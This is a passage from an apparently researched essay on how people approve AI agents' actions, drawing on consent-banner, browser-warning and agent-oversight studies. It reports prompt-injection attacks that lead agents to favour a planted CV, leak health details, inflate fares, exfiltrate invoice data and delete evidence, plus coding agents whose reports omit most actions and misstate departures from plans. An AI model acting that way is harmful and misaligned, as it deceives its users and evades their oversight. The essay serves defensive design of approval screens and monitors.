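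That screen is now obsolete, since many apps request a permission only when they need it. But agent prompts can fail in the same two ways. A developer may not read a shell command, or may read it without knowing what it does.

### How button design changes the answer

European law requires websites to get consent before they use cookies for purposes such as advertising. (Cookies are small files that let a site recognise a visitor.) The resulting consent banners have let researchers test button designs on large numbers of people.

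Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested nine cookie consent banners on more than 36,000 visitors to a German shopping website. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) ran a field experiment on these banners with 40 people. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, had American volunteers install a browser extension that showed them randomly chosen banners on thousands of websites for a week. With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time in everyday browsing and 65% on sites the researchers had told them to visit.

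| Change to the banner | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Accept" as a highlighted button instead of a text link (Utz and colleagues) | Acceptance rose from 39% to 51% on phones and from 21% to 27% on computers |
| All boxes ticked in advance (Utz and colleagues) | Acceptance of everything rose from under 0.1% to about 30% on phones and 10% on computers |
| No refusal button on the first page (Nouwens and colleagues) | Consent rose by 22 to 23 percentage points |
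| "Reject all" behind an extra click (Farronato and colleagues) | Refusals fell by 9.4 points in everyday browsing and 17.8 on assigned sites |
| "Accept all" at the top of the list (Farronato and colleagues) | Acceptance rose by at most 3.8 points |
| Different button colours (Farronato and colleagues) | Little or no effect |

People tend to choose the option that takes the least effort, so pre-ticked boxes and hidden refusal buttons have large effects. The evidence on highlighting is mixed. In the comparison from Utz and colleagues shown here, "Accept" was the only option and visitors could ignore the banner, so a more visible button may have got more of them to respond. Farronato and colleagues changed the colours of options that were all visible.

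A change in consent rates doesn't show that people made mistakes, because there is no right answer about whether to accept cookies. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) reports an experiment with 150 students that came closer to measuring mistakes. Some students saw a highlighted "select all" button, which accepted every purpose even if they had ticked only some of the boxes. They agreed to more purposes than students without the button, were worse at remembering what they had chosen, and regretted their choice more often when reminded of it.

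#### When the big button is "Allow"

These results suggest that an approval prompt with a prominent "Allow" button and refusal hidden in a menu will get more approvals of both good and bad actions. The increase won't be the same size as with cookie banners. Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of prompts, so their refusals can't fall by 9.4 percentage points. But a vendor that looked only at the approval rate could mistake the effect of hiding refusal for an improvement in the agent. Making approval and refusal equally easy to reach would be fairer.

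The designer must also decide what happens when someone closes the prompt without answering. In everyday browsing, closing the cookie banner was the second most common response, after accepting all cookies. More than half of participants (52.2%) thought closing it rejected cookies, although most American websites treat it as acceptance.

Farronato and colleagues calculate that, among the banner designs they considered, consumers do best when all the options are visible and closing the banner counts as acceptance, because most people want to accept. By the same reasoning, an agent could treat a closed prompt as approval because most of its actions are fine, but only if a wrong approval does about as much harm as a wrong refusal. A payment to a forged account can cost the office manager's firm far more than a late payment to the right one, so closing a payment prompt should count as refusal.

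Farronato and colleagues also varied how often people saw banners. Half of the participants saw one at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, but their choices did not differ significantly. This is some evidence against the idea that people choose differently when prompts come less often, but weak evidence about habituation, because participants had presumably seen hundreds of cookie banners before the experiment. Many also wanted to accept cookies and would have done so however carefully they read the banner.

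### Warnings that people heed

By 2013, many security researchers believed that users ignored almost every warning. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) tested this belief using records of 25.4 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Malware warnings appeared when a site might install harmful software, and phishing warnings appeared when a site might trick visitors into giving away information such as passwords. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a site's identity, which could mean that an attacker was intercepting the connection but often meant that the site's owner had set something up wrong.

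| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People therefore heeded most warnings in five of the six categories. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) also found that Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings. Browsers have changed since then, so these rates don't describe current warnings, but they show that people can take warnings seriously.

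In two earlier laboratory studies, between 55% and 80% of participants clicked through a slightly older version of Firefox's certificate warning, a much higher rate than in the field study. In one of the two, 46% of participants said they had done so because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The warning's wording had changed by the time of the field study, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the difference supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than working developers.

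#### What the heeded warnings had in common

The rate of false alarms is probably the most important difference between the kinds of warning. Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were correct, so a user who ignored one was almost always making a mistake. Certificate warnings were much less reliable. An earlier study had found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered false certificate warnings. Users who clicked through certificate warnings usually came to no harm, and they may have learned to ignore later ones.

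All these warnings were rare compared with an agent's prompts. Chrome browsers that displayed any malware warnings averaged 2.8 in about five weeks, compared with 3.7 for certificate warnings. That difference looks too small to explain why people clicked through 23% of malware warnings and 70% of certificate warnings. However, the certificate warnings do show some sign of habituation. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about untrusted issuers, the most common certificate error, but only 57% of those about expired certificates. They also clicked through the common ones faster.

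People can easily miss a rare error among hundreds of prompts, but they have a reason to stop and read each prompt if prompts are rare and usually signal a real problem.

The design of the warnings also favoured the safe choice. They filled the page and offered a button for leaving, and Chrome hid the way past its malware warning behind a small "Advanced" link. The extra effort may not have deterred anyone, though. Users needed two clicks to get past Chrome's malware and phishing warnings but only one to get past Firefox's, yet they clicked through Chrome's more often. About 85% of the people who reached the last of three steps in Firefox's certificate warning completed that step.

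Akhawe and Felt suggest that users decide once and that another click won't change their minds. They didn't set out to test this, and the two browsers differed in other ways. But their explanation fits the cookie results if an extra click mainly influences people who don't care much about the outcome. A visitor who wants to read an article won't look for the "Reject all" button, but someone determined to open a blocked site will find the "Advanced" link.

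#### Why Chrome and Firefox differed

The certificate figures exaggerate how differently Firefox and Chrome users behaved. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site's faulty certificate, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who leaves one such site and visits another nine times. In Firefox she sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome she sees ten and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%, although she made the same decisions. The "don't ask again" option in Claude Code can change the tool's approval rate in the same way.

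Chrome also blocked some important sites completely when their certificates failed, so its users had no chance to heed an ordinary warning there. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this accounts for at most 15 points of the 37-point gap between the browsers. The rest may come from the warnings' design, the repeated requests or differences between users.

Technical skill didn't seem to make people more cautious. Linux users clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% of Windows users. People who used Chrome's daily test version clicked through 55% of its malware warnings, more than twice the rate for the standard version. The pattern didn't hold for every warning, and Akhawe and Felt only assumed that these users were more skilled. These results are still a reason not to expect developers to read an agent's prompts carefully just because they understand them.

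### How far the comparison holds for agents

A browser shows a malware warning because it has detected something suspicious about a site. An agent often asks for approval only because an action belongs to a category, such as sending mail or running a command. The user asked for the task, and the action is usually what she wanted. Most approval prompts are therefore more like certificate warnings, which have many false alarms, than malware warnings.

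Each of an agent's prompts contains a new command or email, which may slow habituation but doesn't prevent it. The permissions in Vance and colleagues' app store also varied, and students still became less careful when the screen kept the same look. When the look did change, they only had to look for four permissions they already knew. A flashing prompt might get the office manager to look at a supplier's account number, but she couldn't tell from the flashing whether the number was right.

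Refusing an agent's action also tends to be more trouble. Visitors to the German shopping site could ignore the cookie banner and keep reading, and the students could pick another app from a list of ten. A developer who refuses a command may have to explain what she wants instead, and the agent may stop working in the meantime. This gives her a stronger reason to approve than most people in these studies had.

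On the other hand, the office manager is more likely to find out about a bad decision. Someone who accepts advertising cookies may never notice any harm, but she will notice when 4,000 hinges arrive. A few such experiences could make her more careful, just as the programmers who had missed silent defects seemed to become more careful after seeing their results.

The app store experiment is the closest match to an agent's prompts, because students had chosen the apps themselves and the requests varied. But more than a third of the permission screens they saw included a forbidden permission, and they knew which four permissions to refuse. People who approve an agent's actions usually see far fewer bad requests and have no list of what to refuse, so they may well do worse than the 55% that students managed after three weeks with an unchanging screen.

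## What happens when someone wants the wrong action approved?

The office manager's detection rate for an agent's random mistakes is an average over glaring ones, such as an order for 4,000 hinges, and subtle ones. An attacker can choose which wrong action to use, and would choose only subtle ones.

Some of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were much harder to catch than others. An attacker planting a defect would choose one of the hardest, so the programmers would probably catch fewer of these than the 39% they averaged in the study.

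Attackers can also choose the moment. The manager might question a payment request that came out of nowhere, but probably not one that arrives in the week when the supplier's invoice is due. And attackers can try more than once. If she catches a share *d* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − *d*ⁿ

Even if she detected 90% of attacks, she would have a 52% chance of approving at least one of seven. In practice, catching the first should make her more careful. If she reports it, the firm can also try to find out how the attacker got in, so refusing an attack can be worth more than refusing a random mistake.

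### When the agent works against its user

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice that someone has compromised their AI agent. They recruited 303 people online, most of them frequent AI users, and gave each person three of nine tasks. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. When ranking job applicants, it favoured one whose CV contained hidden instructions. When booking a flight, it told the airline about the user's recent heart surgery. When comparing two ride services, it added $10 to one of the fares.

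Li and colleagues then asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Among those who had seen only a one-time risk notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% could also describe the attack correctly. Someone who thought a cover letter read oddly but couldn't say why would count only towards the first figure. That figure is more relevant to approval, because a reviewer can refuse an action on a vague suspicion.

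Neither figure is a detection rate, because the researchers asked what participants had noticed, not whether they would have stopped it. Some of the unsure participants would presumably have let the action through. All the groups worked with a compromised agent, so the results don't show how many people would have reported something odd when nothing was wrong. Some attacks also left little to notice. In an email task, the agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. Nobody could spot the inflated fare without knowing the real one.

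The 8.6% is also probably a share of tasks, although the paper describes it as a share of participants. Another table in the paper counts 85 participants who perceived an attack and 218 who did not, which would mean that 28% noticed at least one.

#### Experts did no better

| Warning that participants saw | Everyone | IT and coding experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
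| Reminder beside every response | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Participants with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than the others, whichever warning they saw. In two coding tasks, they noticed 0% and 9.1% of the attacks, compared with 8.1% and 13.5% for the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's output and take the process that produced it for granted.

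These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the paper gives no significance test for them. The difference by education, however, was statistically significant. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, and people with less education noticed 10.7%. The study is a good reason not to rely on expertise for protection, but it doesn't establish that expertise makes people easier to deceive.

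Li and colleagues also argue that people know which tasks are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants gave their highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, to an attack that made the agent exaggerate a patient's depression score, yet they noticed it only 7.3% of the time. This is weak support for the claim because the sample questionnaire describes the manipulation before the severity question, so the ratings don't show what participants thought while they were working.

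#### Which warnings helped

Only 24% of participants noticed the one-time notice. The reminder and the interrupting alert both did better, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The paper gives conflicting group sizes, about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. Only the second set fits its overall figure of 14.1%.

The alert helped most where participants could check the output quickly. It raised the share who noticed the attack from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for web searches that returned invented citations. For travel bookings and email, which took more work to check, the share rose only from 8% or 9% to 15%. Each rate with the alert comes from only about 20 people. Still, the pattern fits the ballot experiments, in which a reminder got voters to look at the printout but a list helped them find the error.

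In this experiment, the alert appeared when the agent produced something suspicious. A real product would have to detect the attack before warning anyone, and if it could do that reliably, it could block the action instead.

Warnings can also reassure people who should be worried. Participants who missed the attack often said they trusted AI more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One said the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety".

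### Web pages designed to get a yes

A web page can steer an agent towards the wrong action without hidden instructions. Many sites use "dark patterns", designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight by watching recordings of it at work. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as refusal.

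In ten of the 16 tasks, people overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone. They did equally well in four and worse in two. The paper's text counts the four ties as improvements. On average across the tasks, 85% of people overseeing the agent avoided the manipulation, compared with 72% of people working alone.

This good result is probably due in large part to Operator rather than to the people overseeing it. When the researchers had tested Operator without a human supervisor, it avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. At least 90% of the people overseeing it also avoided the manipulation in those 11 tasks, but they did much worse in the five where Operator had left the decision to the user.

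| Manipulation | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |

People overseeing the agent avoided these five manipulations 54% of the time on average. Each row in the table is based on about a dozen people or fewer, so the individual figures are unreliable. Still, when an agent stops at the right moment, the user may well tell it to go ahead.

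People did better on these five than when working alone, where they averaged 33%. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to caution. Participants often stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, without identifying the manipulation. Every website contained a manipulation, so stopping always counted as a success. On ordinary websites, the same caution would also lead people to stop safe tasks.

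People also seemed to look at less when they oversaw the agent. Participants reported no manipulation after 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. An attacker who can influence the agent's choice may therefore not need to hide the alternatives.

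### Three attacks outside AI

#### Giving an app access to an account

Since October 2024, criminals posing as IT support have phoned companies and persuaded employees to approve an app's access to the company's Salesforce account, where many firms keep customer records. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) warns that such an approval bypasses many of the usual defences, including password resets. Because Salesforce itself has granted the access, the criminals' activity can look like that of a trusted app.

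Google was one of the victims. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025), the thieves got business contact details, most of them already public. In some of the attacks on other companies, the thieves named the app "My Ticket Portal" to match the story they told on the phone. In every attack, they relied on persuasion and didn't exploit any flaw in Salesforce.

The approval screen in such an attack can be completely accurate. Microsoft describes similar attacks on cloud service users, in which the consent screen lists every permission the app will receive. But the list doesn't show who controls the app, and the caller has already given the employee a reason to approve it.

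Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that companies let only a few trusted administrators approve new apps and consider keeping a list of safe ones. The employee on the phone then can't approve the wrong app, though an administrator still could.

#### Approving a sign-in to stop the requests

Many companies have staff confirm each sign-in by tapping "Approve" on their phones. An attacker with a stolen password can trigger hundreds of these requests in a short time. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, explains that people may approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or because they assume it is genuine.

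A user can answer such a request correctly just by knowing whether she is trying to sign in. People still approve these requests, which shows that an attacker can succeed by asking often enough, even when the right answer is obvious. Each denied request is also a warning, because it arrives only after someone has entered the right password. CISA therefore recommends that users report the requests they deny and that their employers investigate.

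#### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). In a statement on the day of the theft, Bybit (2025) said it happened during a scheduled, routine transfer between two of its own wallets, so the signers were expecting a request.

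At least three people had to approve the Bybit transfer. The attackers had tampered with the website the signers used (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). The signers saw what looked like the routine transfer, but their signatures gave the attackers control of the wallet. The website also displayed the correct address, according to a Bybit statement quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025).

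The signers also had separate hardware devices for approving transactions, but an investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said they had approved this one without checking its full details on those devices. Checking might not have helped, since Rivas and colleagues point out that the underlying data wasn't in a form people could read, which made the false transaction easy to mistake for the real one. Bybit had also approved a similar-looking transaction for legitimate reasons a month earlier.

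Requiring several approvals helps only if the approvers can check independently. Bybit's signers all relied on the same website, so one attack on it deceived them all.

### Defences and their gaps

#### Entering a number from the other device

With number matching, the sign-in screen shows a different number for each request, and the user types that number into her phone instead of tapping "Approve". If an attacker is trying to sign in, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the user doesn't know what to type. She can no longer approve the request by accident or just to make the requests stop.

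An attacker may still persuade the person approving a request to cooperate. SecurityWeek reports that CISA considers number matching resistant to repeated requests but still vulnerable to phishing. The FBI's *Kali365 Phishing-as-a-Service Kit Hijacks Microsoft 365 Access Tokens* (2026) describes emails that get people to enter a different kind of code on a genuine Microsoft page, which gives the attacker's device access to their account. Entering the code doesn't prove that they started the request or know what it is for.

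If the office manager had to copy a number from her agent's order screen, she couldn't approve an order on her phone without access to that screen. But she could still copy the number correctly and send the order to a forged address.

#### Showing the details on a separate screen

The bank can send the payee and amount it has received to a device that neither the agent nor the manager's computer controls. The manager compares them with the firm's own records and approves the payment on that device. An attacker who has taken over her computer can change the web page but not the device's display. Rivas and colleagues say that hardware devices that show readable transaction details can help even when an attacker fully controls the signer's laptop.

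This defence requires her to read and understand the details, but in the bank experiment most transfers with one wrong digit went through. It also doesn't protect her if she checks the number against the same forged invoice the agent used.

#### Binding the approval to the exact action

Software can make an approval valid for one action only. When the manager clicks, the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the recipient, amount and attachment. It computes the hash again just before the payment goes out. If an attacker or a faulty agent has changed anything since she approved it, even one digit, the hashes won't match, and the software will reject the payment and ask for a new approval.

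Binding an approval to one exact action doesn't help if the action was already wrong when the person approved it. Bybit's signatures belonged to one exact transaction, but it was the attackers' transaction, not the one on the signers' screens. After the theft, the wallet service added a check that each signature matches the transaction submitted with it. Rivas and colleagues found that the service now rejects mismatches, but they note that attackers who controlled the website could have changed what the signers saw anyway. The software therefore has to compute the hash from the same data that the trusted screen displays.

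The hash must also cover everything that affects the result. If a developer approves a command that runs a script but the hash covers only the command, someone could change the script afterwards without voiding the approval.

#### Leaving out the agent's own description

A compromised agent can describe a payment to a thief as a routine payment to a supplier. The approval software should therefore build the prompt itself, taking the full email address, account number and attachment directly from the pending action, and the agent should have no way to add to the prompt or reword it. People do rely on the agent's account of what it is doing. Some participants in Tang and colleagues' study followed only Operator's written plan and didn't watch its actions.

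But attackers can sometimes write the details too. The criminals had named their app "My Ticket Portal", so a prompt built from the app's real details could still have displayed that name. Similarly, a file called "purchase order" may contain something else. And without an explanation, a reviewer may not understand the raw details, as the Bybit transaction shows.

Rivas and colleagues suggest one more safeguard that doesn't depend on what anybody reads. They think a separate service that checked transactions against fixed rules might have prevented the Bybit theft. The furniture maker could have a rule that payments go only to accounts already in its supplier records. A forged invoice would then fail even if the manager approved it, unless the attacker had first persuaded someone to approve a change to the records.

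## Does better information on the approval screen help?

Fixed rules can't settle every action, so people still have to judge many of them from the approval prompt, which often shows too little. In 31 of the 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, part of the problem was a prompt that showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that script contains. A command to build a project can start a malicious component that reads the user's passwords. A developer could read both prompts carefully and still approve them. Nobody knows how many of the 31 users would have refused if they had seen the effects, but reading the command more closely often wouldn't have revealed them.

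The researchers propose YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of the files that changed instead of guessing what a command will do. In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could see the effects undid the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so the user would have had to catch them in the final review.

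Once an agent has read a password, that can't be undone, so YoloFS requires approval before the agent opens a sensitive file, and the prompt names the file. Sent emails and completed payments are also hard to reverse, so the approval prompt has to show their effects in advance.

### When every step is allowed

Sometimes even a complete description of the next action isn't enough. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

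The user has allowed the agent to send email and approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The action is wrong only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. The user could discover this by opening the attachment, but not if the file held innocent-looking totals calculated from accounts she had told the agent to leave out.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, on four principles:

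- Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so that she doesn't have to remember it.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a record of what the agent did and not from the agent's description (and check again if any of them changes after approval).
- State the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps in one place. For the invoices, the screen states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
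- Link each claim to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

The ledger doesn't show the user that sending the file would break her rule, so she has to compare the stated effect with her own words at the top of the screen.

#### The experiment

Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each used one of four screens to make 12 decisions, or 960 in total. Half of the requests were attacks. The first screen had only a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also had the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth, the ledger, organised the same facts as the third around the effect of the action.

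| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instruction and log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The unsafe approval rate fell by 31 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Almost three quarters of that fall came from giving people more facts, and the rest came with the ledger, which reorganised the same facts. People also understood the situation better, answering 82% of comprehension questions correctly with the ledger, compared with 57% with the short description.

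It is unclear whether reorganising the facts helps. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. That is a difference of ten approvals, and two people who approved all six of the unsafe requests they saw would produce twelve. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. Under their statistical model, the true effect has a 95% chance of lying between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). They would have needed at least 75 people per screen, instead of 20, to have a good chance of detecting a real effect of about eight points.

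A study of a different task gives some support for the idea. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 students check worked solutions to school maths problems. Students who saw the solution as plain text found the wrong step 66% of the time. Those who saw the same reasoning as a diagram, as simple code or in colour-coded steps found it 79% to 85% of the time. Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so students had good reason to keep looking. They also had everything they needed on the screen, which an approval screen can't always offer.

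#### If attacks were rare

Attacks made up half the requests in the ledger experiment, far more than an office manager would see. If only one request in 100 were harmful and people behaved as they did in the experiment, then over 10,000 requests, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about 31 more harmful actions. People would also refuse about 580 more legitimate requests and spend roughly 47 more hours deciding.

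This is only a rough illustration. The rise in false refusals comes from seven decisions out of 120 and could be chance. People would also probably catch a smaller share of attacks if attacks were rare. But the illustration still shows why a screen that is worth using for payments may not be worth using for every routine email.

#### Who checks the ledger?

The ledger's statements about effects were correct in the experiment, but in a real product, monitoring software would have to work out those effects. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately on 120 harmful actions. It flagged 107, missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to decide on the other six. It also flagged five of 120 harmless actions and couldn't decide on two.

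Software that blocked every action the monitor flagged or couldn't decide on would stop 94% of the harmful actions and 6% of the harmless ones. People using the ledger stopped 76% of the harmful actions and 14% of the harmless ones. The two tests weren't matched, so the comparison is rough. The monitor also had a complete record of what the agent had done; when parts were missing, it flagged only 51 of the 80 harmful actions that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Even so, if software can usually tell whether a file contains forbidden data, it's doubtful that a person should be the one to judge.

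The ledger could also create automation bias. If its summary of the effect is wrong, users who trust it may approve something they would have questioned in a plain log. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk and call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries. The ledger also did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests with each screen. This may be because one statement is too short to explain the chain.

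### Faster checking that catches no more errors

In three Microsoft Research studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The results suggest that a clearer screen can make people feel better informed without making them better at catching errors.

In the first study, participants found the agent's log long and repetitive. They got a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the saving from annual aquarium passes. A small detail could cause a large error. For example, the aquarium charged Washington State residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had prompted them about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

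The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Each summary came with different questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the questions were. But the flowchart's poor result fits the participants' tendency to accept an answer because the agent's steps looked sensible.

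For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the log and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old screen and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old screen | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
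| Average confidence after missing one (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants were slightly more accurate with the new screen, but they didn't catch more errors. They caught 13 wrong answers with each screen, and the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. These counts are worked out from the percentages and averages in the paper.

The rise in confidence is more worrying, because a user who wrongly feels sure has no reason to look again. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements caused it. They based the ticks on the agent's log, so a requirement the agent wrongly recorded as met still got one. Participants could also search the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real benefit of the new design. The study had so few participants that the changes in speed and confidence are uncertain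 too.

*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain in speed. With a redesigned display, eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about an agent's log, compared with 145 seconds with an existing display. But the task was to find information in the log, and someone who finds it quickly may still not notice when it's wrong.

#### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

An approval screen can only be as reliable as the source of its information. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had done in 5,851 real sessions. A report mentioned about one in 11 of the agent's actions. Reports tended to resemble the agent's stated plan more closely when the agent had departed from it.

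A good summary leaves out most actions. The one-in-11 figure also slightly understates how complete the reports are, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. "I updated all the tests" would count as one action even if the agent had edited 20 files. However, the reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a user can't rely on the agent to write more when there is more to check. This supports the ledger's use of recorded events.

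### When explanations help

People often agree with an AI more when it explains itself, whether or not it is correct, according to the research summarised in *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026). Having an agent explain why its action is right may therefore not help people notice when it is wrong.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that an explanation helps when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. A person can do the task herself, check the answer or accept it unchecked. An explanation changes little if checking it takes about as much effort as doing the task.

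Five experiments with 731 people tested whether showing an AI's proposed route through a maze helped them catch its mistakes. The AI suggested one of four exits and was correct 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions with the highlighted route as without it. On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, the route reduced wrong acceptances. Routes that were easier to check helped more than ones written out as "left, up, right". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

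The highlighted route always exposed the mistake, which few agents' explanations do. An agent's note that an order of 4,000 hinges matches the last one takes the manager two seconds to read but doesn't help her check anything. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify an answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains itself.

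#### Source passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, studied a task similar to checking an office form. They asked 162 people to judge whether an AI had filled in tables correctly with facts from news articles about conservation research. About 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by an AI.

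Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, at 86%, 83% and 81%. That hides a large difference in the kind of mistakes people made. Let *A* be the share of all entries that people accepted and *C* the share they judged correctly. With 30% of the entries wrong, the share of wrong entries they accepted is

(*A* − *C* + 0.3) / 0.6

| What people saw | Wrong entries accepted | Correct entries rejected | Average time |
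|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 26% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 19% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 60% | 2% | 25 seconds |

People who saw the explanation accepted about three times as many wrong entries as those who saw the paragraphs. This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers told the AI to justify each entry but told participants that a different AI would check it. Explanations from an AI that actually checked the entries might work better.

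*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations did not increase overreliance in a fact-checking study. Participants could also open two passages of evidence for each claim, and 64% of them opened both every time. Some used the evidence to recognize that persuasive explanations were misleading. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the people who saw an explanation had no access to the article. The most likely way to reconcile the two results is that an explanation does the most harm when it replaces the evidence.

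### Three approval screens

The following untested screens for the furniture maker's office manager apply these findings to an email, a form and a payment.

#### An email

| Part of the screen | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Her request | "Reorder cabinet hinges, same as last time" |
| Recipient | The full address, with a note that it matches the supplier record |
| Quantity | 4,000 (last order: 400) |
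| Attachment | The purchase order, already open, with the names of the files it was made from |
| Can she undo it? | Not once the email is sent |

The most useful item to show is the previous quantity, which the software should take from the firm's order records. The manager no longer has to search for it, so a 30-second check might take three seconds. In the earlier cost example, the full check was worth doing only if a mistake would cost more than about $357. Cutting the time to a tenth lowers that threshold to about $36.

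The screen includes her own request because she asked for the "same as last time", which makes 4,000 wrong. The list of files would show a purchase order containing data she had wanted to keep private. The last line is useful because Salerno and colleagues found that software practitioners wanted to know whether they could undo an action, as well as whether it matched their request.

#### A form

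Suppose the agent fills in a form to renew the workshop's insurance.

| Question | Agent's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | 14 | The line of the October payroll that gives the total |
| Flammable liquids on site | None | No source found; the agent assumed this |
| Fire precautions | A three-sentence summary | The relevant paragraphs, with a link to the full safety report |

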